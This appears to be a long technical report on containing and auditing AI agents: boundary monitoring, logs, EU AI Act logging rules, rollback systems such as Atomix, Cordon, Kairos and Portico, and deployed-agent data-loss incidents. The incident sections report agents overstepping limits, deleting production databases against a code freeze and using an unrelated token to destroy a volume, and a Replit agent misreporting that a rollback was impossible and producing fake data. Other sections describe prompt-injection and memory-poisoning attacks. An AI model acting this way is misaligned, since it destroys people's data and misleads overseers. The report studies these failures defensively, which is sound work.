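One remedy is to install the security software inside the virtual machine as well. The software can then monitor individual programs again, but an agent that gained full control of the machine could switch it off. The other remedy is to monitor the boundary from outside, where the harness receives tool calls, the proxy passes web requests and the host shares its folders. Software at those points can send alerts immediately, and code in the virtual machine can't reach it. It can't identify which program inside caused a request, but any action that harms something outside generally has to pass through one of these points. For most operators, the boundary is probably the better place to start.

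Anthropic also moved Cowork's local connectors, the programs that link the agent to other software on the computer, out of the virtual machine, partly because they were harder to audit inside it. The connectors are now less isolated, and administrators have to decide which ones to trust, as they would with any other program a user installs.

### Harm that looks like an authorised call

If a hidden instruction on a web page leads an agent to email a customer list to a stranger, every field in the log entry can look normal. Anthropic therefore inspects tool results before the model reads them, even though this adds delay.

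A log can still help afterward if it contains more than the calls. Shah and Kathrotia would also record where each piece of the model's input came from and how much the operator trusts it. An investigator could then trace the email back to the web page. The trail may cross several sessions. In one of their examples, an agent reads a poisoned page and saves part of it to memory, and a later session loads that memory and takes a forbidden action. The later session's log doesn't contain the web page, only a link to an entry in the earlier session's log.

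These labels are more useful for investigating incidents than for triggering alarms. An agent that does online research has untrusted text in its input nearly all the time, so a rule that flagged every email sent after reading a web page would flag most of its ordinary work. Summaries make this worse, because if a summary of fifty steps takes on the lowest trust level of anything in it, a single web page makes the whole summary untrusted.

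More detailed records at the boundary can sometimes distinguish good calls from bad ones. In the Cowork upload attack, a proxy log of destinations would have looked normal because the files went to Anthropic's own address. A log that also recorded a fingerprint of the key on each request would have shown a key that Cowork had never been given. However, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to read the key.

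### Secrets, personal data and how long to keep them

A complete transcript contains everything the agent read. If the agent prints its environment variables while debugging, any password among them goes into the log. Pirch and colleagues note that intermediate messages the user never sees can contain sensitive data. Over a year, the log store may collect secrets from thousands of runs, and more people may be able to read it than can access any one sandbox.

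Keeping keys out of the sandbox also keeps them out of the log. The harness can search each entry for the exact values of other known secrets and remove them before writing the entry. Searching for anything that looks like a password catches more secrets, but it still misses some and also removes harmless text, which may include the argument that explains what went wrong.

For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing prompts and replies separately, with their own access rules, and putting only a reference in the span. Many engineers can then see that a run failed at 14:03, while only a few can read the customer's messages.

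This separation also lets a company delete a customer's data on request without breaking the hash chain. Removing a whole entry would break the chain, but if the chain covers only a fingerprint of the text, the company can delete the text and still verify the chain. An ordinary fingerprint doesn't hide short values, because a computer can try all 100 million possible eight-digit phone numbers in about a minute. Shah and Kathrotia therefore use keyed hashes for identifiers, so that nobody can test guesses without a secret key.

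An operator might keep the log's short entries, with times, tools and approvals, for years and the full text for a few months, because the short entries take up little space and are usually less sensitive. For agents with memory, though, Shah and Kathrotia would keep the original conversation for as long as any memory drawn from it exists, since otherwise nobody could trace a poisoned memory to its source. For a personal assistant, that could mean keeping private conversations indefinitely, so it seems better to give memories an expiry date.

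Attackers can also use logs to mislead the agents that read them. In one experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, attackers sent requests that planted misleading text in monitoring data, and agents that read it damaged the systems they were managing. A company that uses an agent to investigate another agent's transcript should treat the transcript as untrusted text.

### What the EU AI Act requires

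The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law that requires logs from AI systems, but its logging duties don't yet apply. They cover "high-risk" systems, a category based on what a system is for. The category consists of AI for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and parts of law enforcement, and AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

In the Act's 2024 text, Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records have to help identify risks and support monitoring after the system goes on sale. The article lists specific fields, like those in the example entry, only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep any logs they control for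 at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days of learning of them. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has informed the authority, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. A provider that destroys environments automatically should therefore be able to preserve the environment of a failed run.

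The EU changed the timetable in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date but postpones the part that contains Articles 12, 19 and 26. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the new dates for both groups of high-risk systems.

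| Duty | Who | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Record events; keep logs at least six months | providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Report serious incidents without undue delay | providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

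The middle row is marked "on paper" because the duty to report covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed. The duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The last row comes from a separate part of the Act that covers the most capable models and already applies to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

Providers can't yet follow an official European standard for logging. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for the Act, on quality management. The European Parliament reports that the rest were still in development.

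The AI Act classifies systems by their use, with little regard for how much damage they could do. An agent that ranks job applicants from a single read-only folder will have to keep logs, while a coding agent with full access to a company's production database usually won't. If the coding agent deletes customer data, the EU's data protection law may require the company to notify the authorities within 72 hours, but the AI Act won't have required it to keep a record of what the agent did.

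## Controlled experiments on undo, limits and logs

A company can use a good log to find out which customer records a coding agent deleted, but getting them back requires a way to undo the deletion. Researchers have built tools that reverse only part of a run, rather than destroying the whole environment, and tools that hold an action back until it passes a check. They have also tested logs that help trace a failure to its cause and software that withdraws permissions partway through a task. Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from simulated tasks with planted faults.

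### Ways to undo an action

The simplest way to undo an agent's action is to take a snapshot beforehand and restore it if something goes wrong. This works for files and for databases the operator controls.

Another method is to keep every change provisional until a later step, called the commit, makes it permanent. Until then, the agent edits a private copy, or the software holds the agent's outgoing messages in a queue. Undoing a change before the commit only requires deleting the copy or emptying the queue.

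Some actions take effect at once on somebody else's system. The only remedy is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the first, such as cancelling a hotel booking. Cancelling may incur a fee, and other people may already have relied on the booking.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, the agent can cancel the hotel and the car. If the email has already gone out, nothing can recall it, so the software has to hold the email until the bookings have succeeded. Four systems handle these cases differently:

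| System | File changes | Hotel booking | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan's prototype | restores a copy if the command fails | no undo | no undo |
| Atomix | restores the old files or discards the new ones | books at once, cancels if the task fails | holds it until the task succeeds |
| Cordon | discards a private copy | holds it until the whole task passes a check | same as for a booking |
| *Kairos* | discards a private copy | holds it if the rules can't decide | same as for a booking |

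None of them can take back an email after releasing it.

### Snapshots around single commands

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a prototype that runs read-only commands directly, blocks commands on a list of destructive ones, and copies the project folder before running any other command. If that command returns an error, the prototype restores the copy. Otherwise, it deletes the copy.

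Yan made 20 attempts in each of four categories: harmless commands, forbidden commands, commands that failed and commands that made valid changes. The prototype handled all 80 correctly. The agent used a tiny language model, with about 26 million parameters, but that matters little because the experiment tested the software around the model.

A more serious weakness is that the prototype undoes a command only if the command returns an error. A command that deletes the wrong folder usually succeeds, and the prototype then deletes the only copy of the lost files. The method is useful when a software installation breaks halfway, but it offers little protection against an agent that makes a bad decision and carries it out successfully.

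Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but in the paper's timings, installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the prototype and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of 39%. Most of the difference came from copying a 250-megabyte project. At that speed, copying a 50-gigabyte dataset would add about six minutes before every command that might change a file.

### Holding actions until a task succeeds

Atomix groups related actions and settles them as a unit. Each tool needs an adapter, a short piece of code specifying which resources a call touches and whether its effects can be reversed. Reversible actions run immediately, and Atomix compensates for them if the task fails. Atomix queues irreversible actions and notifies the agent that they are waiting.

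Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on 30 simulated retail customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1. They made tool calls fail at random, sometimes after the action had taken effect but before the agent received the reply. When each call had a 30% chance of a fault, the agent using Atomix finished 57% of the tasks with no leftover or duplicate effects. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work gave 53%, one task fewer, and six other methods gave between 0% and 7%.

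The benefit depended heavily on whether the faults were independent or came in bursts. With independent faults in 10% of calls, Atomix finished 73% of the tasks, compared with 27% for an agent with no recovery system. When the faults came in bursts of three, at a similar overall rate, Atomix finished 67% and the other agent 60%. A service outage is more like a burst, so operators may see something closer to the smaller difference.

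The evidence on email is stronger. In 500 trials where the message should not have gone out, Atomix sent none. Checkpoint replay sent 200, the method that relied on compensation sent 400, and the agent with no protection sent all 500. In a matching set of trials where sending was correct, every system delivered all 500 messages, so Atomix wasn't just blocking everything. Two older methods also stopped all the bad messages once the researchers had connected them to the email tool. Atomix needed less code than they did, about 17 lines per tool instead of 30 to 50.

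Atomix also prevented conflicts between agents. In one test, some agents tried to cancel an order while others changed its delivery address. Four agents produced about five contradictory results per run without coordination, but none in 100 runs with Atomix. Locking the whole workflow worked too, but made the agents wait an average of 112 milliseconds.

Atomix's protection depends on the adapters labelling tools correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email tool as reversible, 300 of the 500 unwanted messages went out. Atomix also doesn't check whether an action is valid. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid actions until the researchers added a separate check, which stopped all of them. If a task includes two irreversible actions, the second can fail after Atomix has released the first, leaving a half-finished result that somebody has to fix.

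### Checking a whole task at once

Actions that look harmless individually can cause damage in combination. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage by reading a log that happens to contain a secret key. The agent then summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues, which could leak the key.

Cordon keeps the agent's file changes in a private copy and its outgoing messages in an outbox. It also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one, so it can trace the message back to the log even if the summary no longer contains the exact text of the key. At the end, it checks the changes, messages and permissions together, then commits or discards them.

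The researchers wrote 45 risky workflows and ran them with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14 in time and detected another five only afterward. Cordon stopped all 45. In one workflow, a cleanup command deletes many files in a folder where the agent is allowed to write. An ordinary sandbox permits this, but Cordon stopped it because the number of pending deletions exceeded its threshold.

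The rules that Cordon enforces also define what counts as a violation in the tests, so its perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. A threshold for mass deletion, for example, won't stop an agent that deletes only three files, even if they are the important ones.

Cordon also recovered from all five scripted failures in a separate test, with a median rollback time of about four milliseconds. Chen and colleagues report that tasks took roughly a quarter less time with Cordon, but they exclude the time spent waiting for people to approve actions, which could easily be the longest part of a task in an office.

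### Deciding later, with more evidence

Atomix and Cordon work at the point where the harness executes a tool call, so they have to infer or separately track what a script does after it starts. The monitor in *Kairos* watches the boundary of a microVM, so it covers scripts too. If its rules don't determine whether to allow an effect, it holds the effect and lets the agent continue. The agent sees its file changes in a staged copy and gets a stand-in reply to a held request.

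Suppose a web page tells the agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. Many projects use such scripts legitimately, so the monitor holds the change instead of refusing it. When the script later tries to send out a private key, the rules block the request, and a second language model that reviews held changes discards the script. A person could do this review instead. Holding doesn't work for fetching a web page, because the agent needs the contents before it can continue. The reviewer has to decide before the fetch.

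On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 prompt-injection cases, the system reduced successful attacks on a GPT-4.1 agent from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of the ordinary tasks, about the same as without protection. With a stricter version that refused every doubtful effect instead of waiting, security was about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the ordinary tasks.

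Holding effects reduced task completion more on open-ended tasks. On another benchmark, the protected agent completed 37.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for an unprotected agent, although successful attacks fell from 37.8% to 1.7%. Agents that had to work past one held effect kept 90% of their usual success rate. With two or more held effects, they kept 62%, because later steps often depended on actions that hadn't really happened.

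When attackers could rewrite their instructions after each failure, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The successful attacks were on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewing model treated the attacker's text in that document as part of the user's request.

The benchmarks use simulated tools that exist only in a program's memory, so the researchers connected the monitor through an adapter. The security results therefore test the monitor's decisions, but not whether it can intercept everything at the edge of a real microVM. The researchers timed interception separately, and it added about two milliseconds per file operation and one per network request. They ran each configuration only once, so small differences between systems mean little.

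### What the model keeps after a rollback

Restoring the files doesn't remove the action from the agent's transcript. In *Kairos*, the monitor can't edit that transcript, so it has to notify the agent when it discards an effect. Otherwise, the agent would continue as if the action had worked.

Removing the abandoned steps from the transcript may not be enough either. The server that runs the model often saves its processing of earlier text for reuse. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, saved material from an abandoned attempt changed a later protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the new request didn't contain the abandoned text. Rebuilding the saved material fixed all of them. An operator who runs the model can rebuild it, but a customer of a commercial service may be unable to see what the server has kept.

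### Withdrawing permissions when a step ends

An agent's permissions also create risk when they outlast the step that needed them. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this risk. In one task, an agent adds a timeout setting to a program and briefly needs to edit a second file. Most systems would let the agent keep editing that file for the rest of the run.

Santos-Grueiro's system, Portico, starts the agent with a small set of permissions and a written contract listing what it may request later. When the agent asks for the second file, Portico checks the contract and issues a temporary handle that gives access to that file. The handle stops working when the tests pass. Portico runs the tests itself and ignores any claim by the agent that it has finished. If the tests passed after five minutes, a scoped credential that lasts an hour would keep working for another 55 minutes.

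The main comparison was between Portico and a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed all ten tasks. Afterward, Portico rejected all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, and the other version allowed all ten. In six further cases, the model Qwen3-Coder received a planted instruction to use an expired permission for a harmful action, such as sending data to an outside address. Portico blocked all six, and the other version blocked none.

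These results follow almost directly from the design, since a system that never withdraws permissions will accept old ones. They confirm that Portico works as intended, but they don't measure how often agents misuse leftover permissions unprompted.

On 37 coding tasks, each repeated five times, the agent succeeded 87% of the time with Portico, 97% with a fixed list of permissions, and 21% with only the initial permissions and no way to request more. In another set of 42 runs, the agent completed 31 with Portico and all 42 with a version that never withdrew access. Some contracts had closed access too early or left no way to reopen it.

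On 14 tasks in real open-source projects, the agent finished every task without a forbidden action under all six arrangements, including one with full access. The restrictions therefore made no measurable difference to safety. Restricting access to a database key might still be worthwhile, because a single misuse could do serious damage, but operators probably wouldn't see a benefit on most days.

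Withdrawing a permission also doesn't remove what the agent has already read. If the second file contained a password, the password is still in the transcript, and only egress control can keep the agent from sending it out.

### Stopping a run partway

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the danger of retrying after a time limit in their email trials. In 100 cases where a timeout ended the task before the email should have gone out, Atomix sent no emails, while checkpoint replay and the compensation method each sent the email all 100 times.

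Atomix was still running after those timeouts, but a hard limit that kills the harness would also kill Atomix, since the two share a process. The researchers tested this by killing the process 50 times at each of four points around a database change. The change was lost in all 100 kills before it took effect and in none of the 100 after. None of the 200 kills made the change happen twice. For payments, losing an action is usually better than repeating it, because the operator can check and then try again. These were small software tests on one machine, and Atomix doesn't guarantee the same behavior when several machines share the work.

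Cordon's recovery rules are more cautious about interrupted commands. If a crash leaves evidence that a command ran only partly, Cordon requires a manual review because it can't determine how far the command got. A tight limit on a system like this will therefore create some work for people, which operators should consider when setting the limit.

Memory caps raise a different problem because an agent's memory use varies so much during a run. The containers in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* peaked at four times their idle use, so a fixed cap of 100 megabytes would stop normal work at peak use. Giving each of 512 containers its 200-megabyte peak would prevent this but reserve about 102 gigabytes, most of it unused while the agents are idle. A high cap for each agent, with a group cap below the sum of the individual caps, uses memory more efficiently as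 long as the agents don't all peak together.

### Finding the fault in a log

Shah and Kathrotia tested whether more detailed logs make failures easier to find. Their software adds a record whenever the harness moves information, such as when it reads a web page, shortens the conversation, saves something to memory or rolls back a run. They staged 240 runs and planted a fault in half of them. The faults included a forged source for a web instruction, a user's constraint that disappeared from a summary, and an approval that the agent reused after a rollback.

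| Type of log | Faulty runs detected | Clean runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Detailed records, fixed checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Detailed records, fixed and model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The spans produced so many false alarms because they had no lasting record of approvals, which made approved actions look suspicious. Links between each piece of information and its source were the most valuable addition. Removing them lowered the share of cases in which the detailed records identified the faulty step to 48.3%. Removing approvals and rollback identifiers instead lowered it to 65.0%.

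Fixed checks added a median of 12 to 22 microseconds for most records and 82 microseconds for records of shortening a conversation. A thousand of the slowest records would take less than a tenth of a second, far less than a large model takes to reply once. These timings exclude the extra model calls that the model-based checks need. Those checks raised detection by under seven percentage points, mainly by finding constraints that a summary's rewording had removed.

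Agent Flight Recorder, the system that can post its fingerprints to a public ledger, had similarly low overhead. Shah and Kathrotia report a median of about 48 microseconds per event. In tests on synthetic data, it detected forks, where someone keeps two conflicting versions of a log. For questions about blocked actions and delegated tasks, searching its structured entries gave more precise answers than searching plain text.

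The 98.3% figure probably overstates how well the detailed records would work on unfamiliar failures, because the records were designed to reveal the kinds of faults that were planted, and real failures don't come with a matching field in the log. On Who&When, a collection of logs from failed runs with several agents, the best of three early methods found the responsible step only 14.2% of the time, though the methods and logs differ too much for a direct comparison.

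The absence of false alarms in 120 clean runs is also only limited evidence that false alarms are rare. Even if those runs were typical of normal work, the true rate could be as high as about 2.5%. At that rate, a company with 10,000 runs a day would get about 250 false alarms a day, and its staff would soon stop reading them.

### The limits of laboratory evidence

Researchers have to plant faults because serious failures are too rare to wait for. This lets them compare systems under the same conditions, but it doesn't show how often each fault occurs in practice, which an operator needs to know to decide which safeguards are worth buying. Mohammadi and colleagues describe their fault rates as a way to stress the system and do not claim that real tools fail 30% of the time.

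Atomix's 57% success rate comes from 17 of 30 tasks, a sample small enough that the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 75%. This result is enough to distinguish Atomix from a method that almost always failed, but not to rank it against checkpoint replay. A larger test with 114 runs still found no clear difference between Atomix and checkpoint replay.

The inventors of these systems also chose and set up the competing methods, which may influence the results even if they do it fairly. In the email trials, one older method stopped every bad message after the researchers had connected it to the email tool. In another Atomix test, they left the same method with its default database settings, and it let through messages from every abandoned attempt. A reader who saw only the second test would think the method couldn't handle email. Outside teams could settle such questions by testing each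 system as its own developers would configure it.

The results also depend on the choice of model. The Atomix and *Kairos* tests both used GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. Newer models resist prompt injection better, so the same defence would probably prevent fewer attacks, because fewer would succeed without it. Tests with fixed attacks also don't measure the unexpected routes to a goal that newer models find.

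Each of these experiments tests one control or one integrated system, but the case for disposable environments, hard limits and logs is about using them together. Combining them could create new problems. For example, a monitor might hold an email and give the agent a stand-in reply saying it was sent, and then a hard limit might stop the run. The transcript would show the email as sent even though nobody received it. An investigator would need a separate record of what the monitor released, and a later run that reads the transcript might not send the email.

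A direct test would run the same tasks and faults under all eight combinations of the three controls and measure the damage and how long someone took to notice it. It would need many runs wherever one control is supposed to catch another's failures. For the pair of network blocks in the beta-factor table, the expected number of double failures in 240 runs would be 0.6 if the blocks failed independently and 1.7 if a tenth of their failures were shared. Those numbers are too close to tell apart. In 2,000 runs, the expected numbers would be 5 and 14.

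## Usage data and data-loss incidents from deployed agents

Companies that sell agents can learn from far more than 2,000 runs, because they can record how customers use their products. But they can't plant faults in a customer's work or take the sandbox away from half their users, so their figures show how people and agents behave when a control is in place, and little about the damage it prevents. Reports of accidents in ordinary use, rather than in tests of new models, describe the damage in detail, but nobody knows how many runs went without incident for each accident.

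### What Anthropic's usage figures measure

Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this rate alone doesn't show whether they review them carefully. If 7 of every 100 requests are harmful, a user who reads every request and refuses only the harmful ones has the same approval rate as one who refuses seven at random and usually lets through six or seven harmful requests. Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests should have been refused. Anthropic's observation that users paid less attention to each request as requests accumulated is better evidence of fatigue.

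The operating-system sandbox cut the number of approval prompts by 84%, which makes the agent much more convenient to use. It improves safety only if the sandbox really contains the commands that no longer need approval, or if people read the remaining prompts more carefully. The drop in prompts doesn't show whether either is true. Outsiders can at least examine how the sandbox contains commands, because Anthropic has published its source code.

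Claude Code's automatic approver, called auto mode, misses about 17% of overeager actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless commands. Its value also depends on how often agents overreach. If 10 commands in 10,000 are overeager, it stops about eight, lets two through and blocks about 40 harmless ones, so roughly five out of six blocks are false alarms. If 100 in 10,000 are overeager, it stops about 83 and lets 17 through, and about a third of its blocks are false alarms.

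At a 17% miss rate, an agent that attempts five overeager actions in one run will get at least one through about 61% of the time, if the misses are independent. That rate covers only actions that someone recognised as overeager. An action that looked reasonable to every reviewer would count as harmless.

Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching the whole run. Anthropic doubts that this will last, because noticing an agent drifting takes skill and attention, and it gets harder as agents write longer commands or work in groups. The finding may also partly reflect survivorship bias, since people who lost files early on may have stopped using the product, leaving the users for whom automatic approval had worked.

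All these numbers come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and nobody outside the company can recompute them. But the 93% undermines Claude Code's original safety design, and the 17% is a high miss rate for a company to publish about its own safeguard, so there is little reason to suspect that Anthropic has inflated them. The bigger problem is that none of them measures how often accidents happen, so a company could have excellent figures for prompts and blocks while a few of its customers lose all their data.

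### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses called SaaStr, spent nine days building an app on it. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted the live production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

At the time, a Replit app used the same database for development and for live customers, but Lemkin's team assumed the preview version had its own. The agent therefore had write access to the live data as part of its normal work, without needing to find a key or exceed its permissions. It ran destructive commands after some of its queries came back empty.

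Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce one.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later said in X posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback did work, while Fortune (2025) describes him recovering the data manually. In both accounts, the data still existed. The Stack quotes product documentation that already described a rollback covering database changes. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly produced fake data and test results. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable records, so after an accident the operator should check the backups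 directly before asking the agent anything.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced several changes within days. The most important was a separate development database, which was first released in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the company's documentation, and planned a mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making any. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted it would enforce a freeze.

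According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read replica, an up-to-date copy that it can't write to. This protects the live records from the kind of deletion Lemkin suffered, even if the agent misreads or ignores its instructions. The agent could still disclose the data it reads.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The Financial Times reported that in mid-December engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used, and that a 13-hour interruption followed. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper's four sources said Kiro had decided that the best solution was to delete the environment and recreate it. That is often a sensible way to fix a fault in a disposable environment, but it causes an outage when customers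 are using the environment.

In a public rebuttal, Amazon blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions an account or tool works under). It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It also disputes the scale, saying that the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer contacted Amazon about it. The service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending.

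The Financial Times also reported that another Amazon agent had caused an outage, but Amazon calls the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon. So a second incident seems to have happened, though AWS customers may not have noticed it.

The two accounts of the December outage differ less than one would expect from the argument over it. The newspaper's sources said AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon says the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that it has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Whether this was a failure of AI or of access control, the agent could delete a live system without a second person's approval.

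Amazon is right that a tired engineer with the same role could have done the same damage. It also told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures to support this. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, which would have helped only if the engineers had kept that setting and read the request. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention".

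The reports give the length of the outage, but not how long Kiro ran or whether it had a time limit. They don't mention any permanently lost data, so this case counts as an outage rather than a data-loss incident. AWS wrote an internal post-mortem but, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, never shared it publicly, and the incident is publicly known only because four people talked to a newspaper.

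### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, describes how the company lost production data on 24 April in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, another firm's coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway.

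The agent found a token, or access key, for Railway's programming interface in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to send one request to delete a volume. The volume turned out to hold the production database, and the most recent backups were deleted with it. Crane says the whole event took nine seconds.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, reproduces the same request as Crane's account, so there is no real doubt about what the agent sent. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be limited. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says that Railway's keys can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so every key has full access. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access, ranging from the whole account to a single project or environment, and says that Crane's token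 was of the broadest kind. He acknowledges that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the job needed.

Crane and Railway are both partly right, and on either account the token in the file gave far more access than the agent's job required. If narrower tokens existed, as Railway says, Crane was wrong that every token reaches everything. But the tokens on Railway's list mostly differ in how much of an account they cover, and Crane wanted one that could only change domains. The only option on the list with permissions for particular actions is OAuth, which Railway designed for outside apps that act for a user. A token limited to the production environment would have been narrower than Crane's but might still have been able to delete that environment's database. A token limited to staging would probably have been safe, but it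 couldn't have managed the live site's domains.

Unlike Replit, PocketOS separated testing from production, but the separation failed because the agent had access to a production key. A staging environment limits the damage only if it contains no credentials for anything else. On a developer's machine, checking for such credentials means searching every file the agent can read.

This agent also had written rules. After the deletion, Crane asked it for an explanation, and it listed the instructions it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Its answer, which newspapers called a confession, is limited evidence of why it acted, because a model may misreport its reasons. The answer does help confirm that the rule against destructive commands was in the agent's input, since Crane says the rule matches Cursor's documented instructions.

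Enforced restrictions can also fail. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which Cursor's agent kept running commands after the user told it to stop. A member of Cursor's staff acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves.

### How PocketOS got its data back

Railway kept a customer's ordinary backups in the same volume as the data. It warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all the backups, but Crane hadn't realized this, and he argues that such copies shouldn't be called backups. Reliability engineers would call the shared volume a coupling factor and the result a common-cause failure, because one request deleted both the data and the backups.

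Railway also keeps off-site backups for disasters such as a fire at a data centre, even for customers who haven't set up any backups. Railway recovered the database, and Tom's Hardware reported that the data came back "apparently in full". Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says the recovery took two days.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether PocketOS's data could be recovered. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while their customers arrived to collect cars. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still charging them. The data was later recovered, but only after this disruption, so operators need to know in advance how long a recovery takes as well as whether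 they can do one.

The recovery also depended on how the agent had deleted the data. In a later thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer had wiped the tables from inside a database and asked for the same help. The responder called the two situations "very different". PocketOS had lost a whole volume, and Railway keeps a snapshot in such cases. The second customer's volume was intact but had no data in it. An agent with an ordinary database password would cause the second kind of loss.

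Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to cancel a deletion. But deletions requested through its API, which scripts and agents use, took effect immediately, as a staff member confirmed in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both the website and the API, and delays the deletion of backups too.

This is a good fix because nobody has to recognise the agent's mistake within nine seconds. Even a request that looks normal does no lasting harm if someone notices within 48 hours that the database is missing. People running a live rental business will notice within minutes, but 48 hours is too short for an archive that people open twice a year.

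Crane also wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message. Approval fatigue is less of a concern here than it was for Claude Code, because a small company very rarely deletes a production volume, so the person receiving the message would probably read it. Scripts that create and remove test databases all day would need an exemption, and someone would have to make sure it didn't cover production.

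### 48,218 files, September 2026

The last case happened on a developer's own Windows computer. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces it to a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in a Russian news report, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, and warns that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

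The developer had asked Claude Code to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. This was one of several jobs on software for analysing stock-options data, and the agent completed most of them, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one that would delete the old copy first.

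The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. By the developer's analysis, the script followed these links into the live project and deleted the files there, rather than deleting the links themselves. The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were in the old copy and 48,218 were working files. The deletions also damaged the local history kept by Git, the version-control system that could normally have restored the files, and the developer had no up-to-date copy anywhere else.

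The script finished in 103 seconds. The agent then told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something. The warning was accurate and more useful than what the Replit agent wrote, but it came too late to stop the script.

A time limit on each command could have helped a little. The script deleted about 540 files a second on average, so a ten-second limit would have cut the total to about 5,400. But that limit would also interrupt many software builds and tests, and losing 5,400 random files from a project might be nearly as bad as losing every file.

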